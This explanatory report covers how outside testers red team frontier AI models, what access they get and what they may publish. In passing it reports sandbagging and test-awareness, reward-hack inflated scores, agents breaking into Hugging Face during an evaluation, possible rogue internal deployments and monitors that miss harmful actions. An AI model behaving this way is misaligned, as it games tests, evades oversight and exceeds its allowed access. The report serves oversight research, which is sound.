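# Public and confidential red teaming of frontier AI models: who gets access and what they may disclose

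## What is red teaming of a frontier model, and who does it?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, cause harm or show a dangerous ability, to learn what it can do. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Computer security specialists later used it for attackers whom a company hires to probe its own network. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now red team their frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

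Testers look mainly for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously. They also try to get past the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to keep users from reaching those capabilities. Testers need to measure both, because weak safeguards matter little if a model has no dangerous capabilities, and a very capable model can seem harmless while its safeguards hold.

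Developers do much of their red teaming with their own staff. Outsiders with more than ordinary access usually work under a contract that sets how deeply they may examine the model and what they may tell the public afterwards.

A red teamer is often a subject expert who spends hours or days testing a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways of doing this. In scenario-based probing, the expert takes a defined scenario and checks how far the model helps with each step. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a loose goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explores how far the model can get. The institute found that expert probing gives deep insight but is expensive. Experts cover fewer areas than automated tests do, and they usually try each scenario only once.

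### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

Suppose a company sells a cooking assistant built on a frontier model and has instructed it never to reveal one secret recipe. Someone running a benchmark test asks it five hundred fixed cooking questions and counts the right answers. Someone running a capability evaluation picks an ability, such as planning and ordering a dinner for twelve on a budget, builds a setting in which the model can show it, and measures how well it does. A red teamer tries to get the recipe out, changing approach whenever one fails. An auditor checks the company's claim to customers that it tested the assistant before launch, reading the logs and talking to the staff to find out whether the claim is true and whether the tests were any good.

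The boundaries between red teaming, evaluation and auditing are loose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or of the company behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit in their sense combines the two and relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. On these definitions, red teaming is one method of evaluation, and an auditor may well use it. The research organisation Transluce is doing similar work to an auditor's. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's own tests for behaviours like deception and manipulation work.

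A red teamer who extracts the recipe from a model proves that it can be done, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Brundage and colleagues note that in penetration testing, the computer-security version of red teaming, an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a team imitating a state's hackers may fail where the real ones would succeed.

### When a model can be tested

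A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Its staff then often use the model inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. The developer may later release the model to the public, and it continues to change the product after release. Outsiders could test the model during training, before internal deployment, or before or after public release.

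Until recently, developers mostly gave outsiders special access only briefly, just before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that external evaluators had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tools and catch obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so customers may get a different version from the one tested.

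The larger objection is that testing just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, when a model with aims its developer did not intend might, for instance, try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which specialises in testing for such scheming, cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into that model-sharing platform. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught it. That seems right, but it is a reason to test earlier as well as at release.

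Some outsiders have since become involved earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months, following models through training, evaluation and internal deployment.

Models also need testing after release. The AI Security Institute says there is reason to retest a model when the developer connects it to new tools, lets it handle longer inputs or allows customers to train it further, or when outsiders discover better ways of using it. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them.

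### Why a test can miss an ability

Nobody, including the developer, knows everything a frontier model can do. Testers have to draw out its abilities by prompting it well, giving it tools, or training it further until it shows the most it can do. They call this elicitation. If they do it badly, they will report that the model lacks an ability it has.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI Security Institute on a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget tried. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound on the model's capability.

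The software around the model, which evaluators call the harness, also affects what the model can do. It supplies tools, memory and retries. A model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks its progress but never finish it in a simpler one.

A model may also refuse a task because of its safety training, or underperform on purpose because it has recognised the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

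Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers can therefore conclude little from a score, high or low, without knowing how the tester got it.

### What each kind of access gives a tester

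A tester using the *public product* has the same access as an ordinary user or criminal, safeguards included. This is the right setting for testing whether the safeguards hold, but a poor one for measuring the underlying model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that usage caps may leave the tester with too few samples for a statistically sound result.

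Developers can also give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Testers can use it to find out whether a model is unable to do something or is only refusing. Companies give this version to few people, partly because a dishonest tester could misuse it.

*Visible reasoning* means the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. A tester who reads them can see whether a model that answered wrongly lacked the right answer or withheld it, and whether it identified the task as a possible test. The GPT-5.5 finding above depended on reading these steps. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have used this access in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described such access as rare across the industry and sometimes limited to a few fixed examples.

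*Further training*, or fine-tuning, lets testers adjust the model using their own data. It can bring out abilities that prompting alone cannot, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. It matters most where customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

*Internal documents* may cover the contents of the training data, the company's own test results, the design of its safeguards and the record of who approved what. METR used non-public material of this sort for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR could not have reached that judgement just by questioning the model, because it was assessing the company's argument.

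Specialists call these kinds of access black-box if they cover only inputs and outputs, white-box if they cover the model's full inner workings, and grey-box if they fall in between. They don't all apply the labels in the same way. Charnock and colleagues count both visible reasoning and the helpful-only version as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class the reasoning as grey-box and put the helpful-only version in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Because usage varies, it is safer to state what the tester received than to rely on a label.

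### Who does the testing

Companies use *paid experts*, such as biologists and security professionals, for knowledge their own staff lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this supplementation because the experts mainly extend the developer's own testing rather than check it.

*Nonprofit evaluators* choose more of their own methods. METR focuses on how much models can do without human help, Apollo Research on scheming, and SecureBio on biology. Commercial firms do similar work. The security company Irregular has tested models for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

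*Government institutes*, mainly the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, have agreements with the companies to test models before release. They can draw on national-security information that private testers do not have.

*Bounty hunters* earn a reward for each weakness they report, with larger rewards for more serious weaknesses. *Open competitions* let a large crowd attack chosen models under published rules. *Uninvited researchers*, including academics, journalists and hobbyists, open an account and get the same access as any ordinary user. Most evaluators have this level of access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

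Red teaming is third-party when the developer chooses or admits the testers. Public red teaming is open to anyone, or to any member of a large, openly defined group, and its results can be published. A bounty programme can be either kind, depending on who may enter and what they may disclose.

### Depth of access and freedom to publish

The grid below places each kind of tester by how deeply they can examine the model and how freely they can publish. The positions are typical, but individual contracts vary.

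| | Company decides what appears | Tester publishes within limits the company sets | Tester publishes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works inside the company** | – | Embedded evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI | – |
| **Gets special access from outside** | Paid experts | Nonprofit evaluators, government institutes | – |
| **Uses the public product** | Bounty hunters bound to secrecy | Bounty hunters who may publish after a fix | Open competitions, uninvited researchers |

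Some of these placements are partly guesswork because the contracts are usually confidential. For example, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues could not tell whether those testers are allowed to discuss their work.

Evaluators with deep access have seldom been free to publish what they find, and the upper right of the grid is empty. One of the closest approaches so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's general position, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety information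 would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

Access inside a company also varies more than the single row suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo did, however, secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work there. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company negotiates both with each tester.

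## On what terms do outside testers get access?

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises the work. Its own staff first decide which risks to examine, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to do well. They then look for testers suited to those risks. They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power when testing GPT-4, and were more interested in misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3.

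OpenAI also chooses which version of the model red teamers test. An early version without safeguards lets them find out what the model can do while there is still time to act on the findings. But this version is awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by launch. If red teamers test the finished product, they see what customers see, but not before customers do.

Some red teamers get a specific threat to test, and others may explore as they like. OpenAI asks both groups to record each prompt and the model's answer, along with the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and why. Its staff turn some of these records into automated tests that they can run on later models.

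The programme has led to changes. Red teamers found a type of wording that got sexually explicit images past DALL-E's defences, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Others found that GPT-4o sometimes spoke in an imitation of the user's voice.

Ahmad and colleagues also list independent assessment as a benefit of outside testing, because outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This claim is harder to accept because OpenAI chooses which risks to test, who tests them and on which version of the model. It also receives the results and decides which of them to describe in the system card, the document it publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards.

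### Testing under a non-disclosure agreement

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center and published its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Some people had come to think of it as an auditor of the AI companies, and a reader who saw its name in a system card could easily have assumed it had done more than it had. METR had done its early work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

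Outsiders could see little of these contracts until November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from several of them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations that test its models before release sign an NDA. They may use their findings in research, but they must submit anything they want to publish for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, but nothing in the excerpts limits its reasons for refusing.

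OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces, the tester's work with that model, and the terms of the contract. Because the terms are confidential, testers cannot tell readers what else they have agreed to keep secret.

Releasing a model to the public lifts only some of these limits. Under one of the contracts, testers may publish results from the public version but still need approval to publish results from any other. This matters most for versions without safeguards, which are never released to the public and reveal the most about dangerous capabilities. The same contract ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a finding about a model's abilities would be mainly of historical interest.

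In return, testers get more than ordinary customers do. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Organisations working on biology and cybersecurity could test the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes had similarly worked with early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3, an earlier model.

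In its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says the compensation never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an organisation that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

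OpenAI used outsiders differently for one model, gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain. Its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst that a criminal might achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments led it to change the final training process. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see what the reviewers had asked for. Readers usually cannot see this when a company approves a report privately.

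The veto did not stop all publication. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after its review. Readers don't know whether OpenAI asked for changes to these reports or withheld approval from others.

### How a veto, a redaction right and a delay differ

An evaluator might test the system a company uses to monitor its own AI agents, find that it misses a fifth of the harmful actions in the test, and conclude that the company should not rely on it.

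A company with a veto can block the report, and the public may never learn that anyone did the test. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish may also soften the wording in advance.

A redaction right lets the company remove specified information but not stop publication. The company might remove the figure and the description of the missed actions, perhaps for the good reason that they would help an attacker. Readers would still learn that the evaluator thinks the system is inadequate, but they would have to take this largely on trust. If the evaluator may mark the cuts, readers will know that some evidence was withheld. If the company may remove *any* non-public information, it could arguably remove the conclusion too, because a judgement about a secret system is based on non-public information.

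A delay gives the company time before the tester publishes the full findings. Computer security researchers commonly accept delays so that the maker of a faulty product can fix it first. In the example, waiting a few weeks while the company fixes its monitoring would do the public little harm and might prevent an attack. Waiting until after the company has released its next model would do more harm, because customers and governments would make decisions about that model without knowing about the finding. A delay with no fixed end would let the company block publication, as a veto would.

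### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In 2026, METR published its first industry-wide assessment without a company veto. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies between 16 February and 16 March. It assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

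Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning. The company also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing inside the company. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR based the public report on the facts it was allowed to disclose, its own tests and published material. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor changes, but they had no right to approve the report.

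METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR let each company leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth took part for a while or whether these four would have stayed if the private reports had been worse. By leaving, a company that disliked its private report could keep its own non-public information from being published, much as if it had a veto, but it could not stop METR from publishing about the others.

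The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

METR says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Some of this is ordinary editorial judgement, and METR stands by its conclusions. But it attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies. Abolishing the veto does not remove that need, because participation is voluntary and a company can decline next time.

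### Anthropic's terms

METR has reviewed the safety arguments in Anthropic's own risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer who has both drafts can check whether the public version leaves out something that would change a reader's mind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument.

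Anthropic shared more for its February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had found the original argument inadequate. It published the updated review alongside the first and explained the differences in an appendix, so readers can see how its opinion changed. METR acknowledged in 2025 that these reviews have a weakness, because it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and a developer who wanted to game the process might succeed.

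METR's staff have also tested systems from inside AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the research organisation Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks and had also found new vulnerabilities.

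In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff a longer-term placement at the company. They work in its offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) and can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

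How much Anthropic can remove depends on how its redaction right is worded. Anthropic describes the right as narrow, but METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment METR published in November. That is about as broad as a redaction right can be. METR also reported that it could say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, which protects readers.

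Anthropic has other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. It isn't obvious how the Accenture arrangement meets this last condition, since Anthropic is one of the two investors.

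### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, several AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access. OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

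On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their tasks and access differ a good deal.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Over four months, Apollo will produce two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a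 conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo has accepted an unusual condition that bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But some problems leave few documents. If an employee said that a manager had pressed the team to skip a test, for example, Apollo might have no other evidence. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

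METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will be able to test checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI and METR agree on which run METR examines and what access it gets, and METR then sets its own priorities. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

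Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December. They can use a few models and read the models' reasoning, along with many past test records. Transluce may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will report what it asked for and what it received. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment.

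Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can see the report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The second restriction is serious if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use.

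Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. The committee can therefore act on findings that the public never sees, but the public could not judge whether the committee had acted well.

*Goodfire* will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models to help monitor and correct their training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. His view is reasonable given the published description, although such work may still make the models safer.

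The main complaint about the programme is that outsiders cannot learn enough about what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

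OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. This process would still discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The published terms support both Mowshowitz's praise for the programme, which nobody forced OpenAI to start, and his conclusion that it falls short of what Altman promised.

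### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta gave METR access to their best internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, so both have shown they can work with an outside evaluator in some depth. Neither has matched the published arrangements for embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google DeepMind has worked with outside evaluators for some time. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) named it as a partner, and METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. But the terms of this work are much less clear than those at OpenAI.

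Even less information is available about xAI, the developer of the Grok models. METR says that xAI has given it access to and free use of its models, which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This is useful, but it isn't an agreed assessment with a public result. METR lists twelve evaluations it carried out in partnership with a developer between 2023 and September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

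### The terms compared

The table covers the arrangements whose terms are at least partly public. The last column shows whether the tester may tell readers about redactions. This permission doesn't require testers to disclose them, and a tester anxious to keep a company's goodwill might not always do so.

| Tester | Access | Length | Payment | Company veto | Redaction | Delay | May disclose redactions |
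|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-release testers at OpenAI (2025 contracts)** | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards or with visible reasoning | Unclear | OpenAI offers it, some decline | Yes | Yes, as a condition of approval | Until OpenAI approves | Unclear |
| **METR at four companies (Frontier Risk Report)** | Best internal models, visible reasoning, non-public information | One month | None | No, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information | No, only a week's notice | Yes, and METR did so where it thought them highly relevant |
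| **METR at Anthropic** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Unclear | None | No | Yes, called narrow by Anthropic but covering any non-public information in November | Unclear | Yes |
| **SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic** | Less than METR | Unclear | Accenture and Anthropic both invest; SecureBio unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Unclear | None announced | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask | Yes |
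| **METR at OpenAI** | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Unclear | None | None announced | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask | Unclear |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A handful of models, visible reasoning, internal tests | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers costs | Only for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions |
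| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask | Unclear |

The biggest change since 2025, shown in the last column, is that Apollo and Transluce can now describe the conditions under which they work. OpenAI's earlier contracts made their own terms confidential. Apollo calls these new rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to its pilot. They let readers tell a well-supported conclusion from one that rests on a small and heavily restricted investigation, although they don't supply the missing evidence.

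### Conditions that evaluators set

The evaluator METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, a form of support it would have to replace at some expense if a company withdrew it. Still, METR can turn down a bad contract without losing its income, and a firm that earns its living from such contracts would find that harder.

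Evaluators also have to persuade companies that they can keep secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists, who developed it and when it is being tested, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions matter because an evaluator that works with several competing companies is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

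Some evaluators are trying to agree on minimum conditions, so that a company cannot choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. Transluce will report its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI follow this design. An evaluator with a fixed list of claims must account for each one, including any it lacked the access to assess, so the report shows where a company withheld access. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

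## Why do companies keep findings confidential?

Few people who work on AI testing think companies should publish everything outsiders find. METR asks companies for more transparency, but it accepted in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that transparency sometimes trades off against security. The dispute is about which facts to withhold and for whose benefit. Companies and evaluators have five main reasons for secrecy, and some serve the public much more than others.

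### Details that would help attackers

A tester's notes may show how to get past a model's safeguards, or which harmful tasks the model does well without them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that even a description of the safeguards could help someone defeat them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that test results reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences.

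The public benefits most from this kind of secrecy, because members of the public would be the likely victims. The company also avoids misuse of its product and the bad press that follows. But preventing misuse justifies hiding only the working details of an attack or a defence. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a weakness exists, how serious it is or whether the company has fixed it, though these facts are sometimes difficult to separate from the working details. The case for secrecy also weakens once a fix is in place.

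### Training methods and compute

Companies also withhold how they design and train their models, what data they use and how much computing power they need. A rival could save a lot of money with this information. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power to match a competitor.

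Companies have become more secretive about training as the stakes have risen. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in 2020, but left GPT-4's out of its 2023 report, citing "the competitive landscape". OpenAI also says little about its training data. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the Stanford University research centre CRFM gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires that data, because it had named only broad sources such as the public internet, partners and users.

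The company is the main beneficiary. There is a public argument as well, since the rival might be a careless developer or a hostile state. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for learning enough about a developer's process to build a similar model, and they rate access to training data as a high risk for it. (Whether the mere news of a capability speeds up competition is a separate question.)

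This reason applies widely because facts about training are often evidence about safety. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the computing power needed to reach the same performance if algorithms had stayed the same. METR saw the estimate and agreed that Anthropic should withhold it from the public, but found that the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that mattered to its own assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared such an estimate, so they knew the evidence existed but still could not check it.

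Fear of rivals can also lead companies to limit what testers see. Evaluators need fewer samples to get a reliable result if they can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. But researchers have used these probabilities to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could plausibly deal with this risk, which seems right for an evaluator with a reputation to lose.

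### Release plans and other market-sensitive facts

An evaluator who tests a model before launch knows the model exists and can often guess when it will be released. Competitors could use this information to time their own launches, and traders could bet on it. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about anything they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns them against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

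Keeping a release date confidential benefits the company, and also any trader who would otherwise be betting against an insider. This secrecy should be short-lived, because the date no longer needs protection once the model is out.

Withholding internal incidents is harder to justify. In describing its own security, METR (2026) placed information about them in its most sensitive category, along with release dates and training processes, and ranked access to unreleased models lower. That makes sense for an evaluator that wants companies to trust it with such information. But the public has little lasting interest in a release date, whereas an incident in which a company lost control of its AI agents would matter to customers and governments for a long time.

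### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Anthropic gave two reasons for its redactions in 2025: to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. A company may also want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits without saying so. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers may keep training data secret partly to defend themselves against copyright claims and complaints about how they handled personal data.

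Some secrecy about data protects the public. Training data may contain private messages or abusive images, and publishing it could harm the people concerned and break privacy law. This is a good reason to withhold the data itself, but not to hide the fact that the company collected it.

A developer may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested, because then a cautious version could do well in safety tests while customers get a more useful one. As an easy remedy, Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identification number, so evaluators and customers could compare versions without learning how they work.

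Any unfavourable finding could be embarrassing, so it matters that Apollo's terms at OpenAI rule out redactions made only to avoid embarrassment. However, outside readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides an embarrassing fact or a trade secret. An evaluator who has read the full text can better judge.

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR published some awkward facts it had learned privately. An Anthropic scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had also found methodological problems in a test of how well the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. These problems were fairly minor, but Anthropic evidently did not treat everything unflattering as confidential. METR had less freedom in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its review depended and could publish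 only its questions.

### Test questions

The last reason, which applies mainly to evaluators, is to keep test questions out of training data. If a model has seen the questions during training, its score no longer shows how well it can handle new ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

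This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet. For instance, GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in a specialised graphics language looked impressive to anyone unaware that its training data might have contained many similar drawings.

A developer could also train for the test on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, or to behave safely only on the tasks in a safety test.

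Keeping parts of a test secret benefits the public because it keeps the test useful. Only the questions and some details of the scoring need to be secret, so evaluators can still publish the results. When the evaluator retires the test, most questions can become public, except those on subjects such as cyberattacks, which may themselves contain harmful information.

### Redactions with more than one purpose

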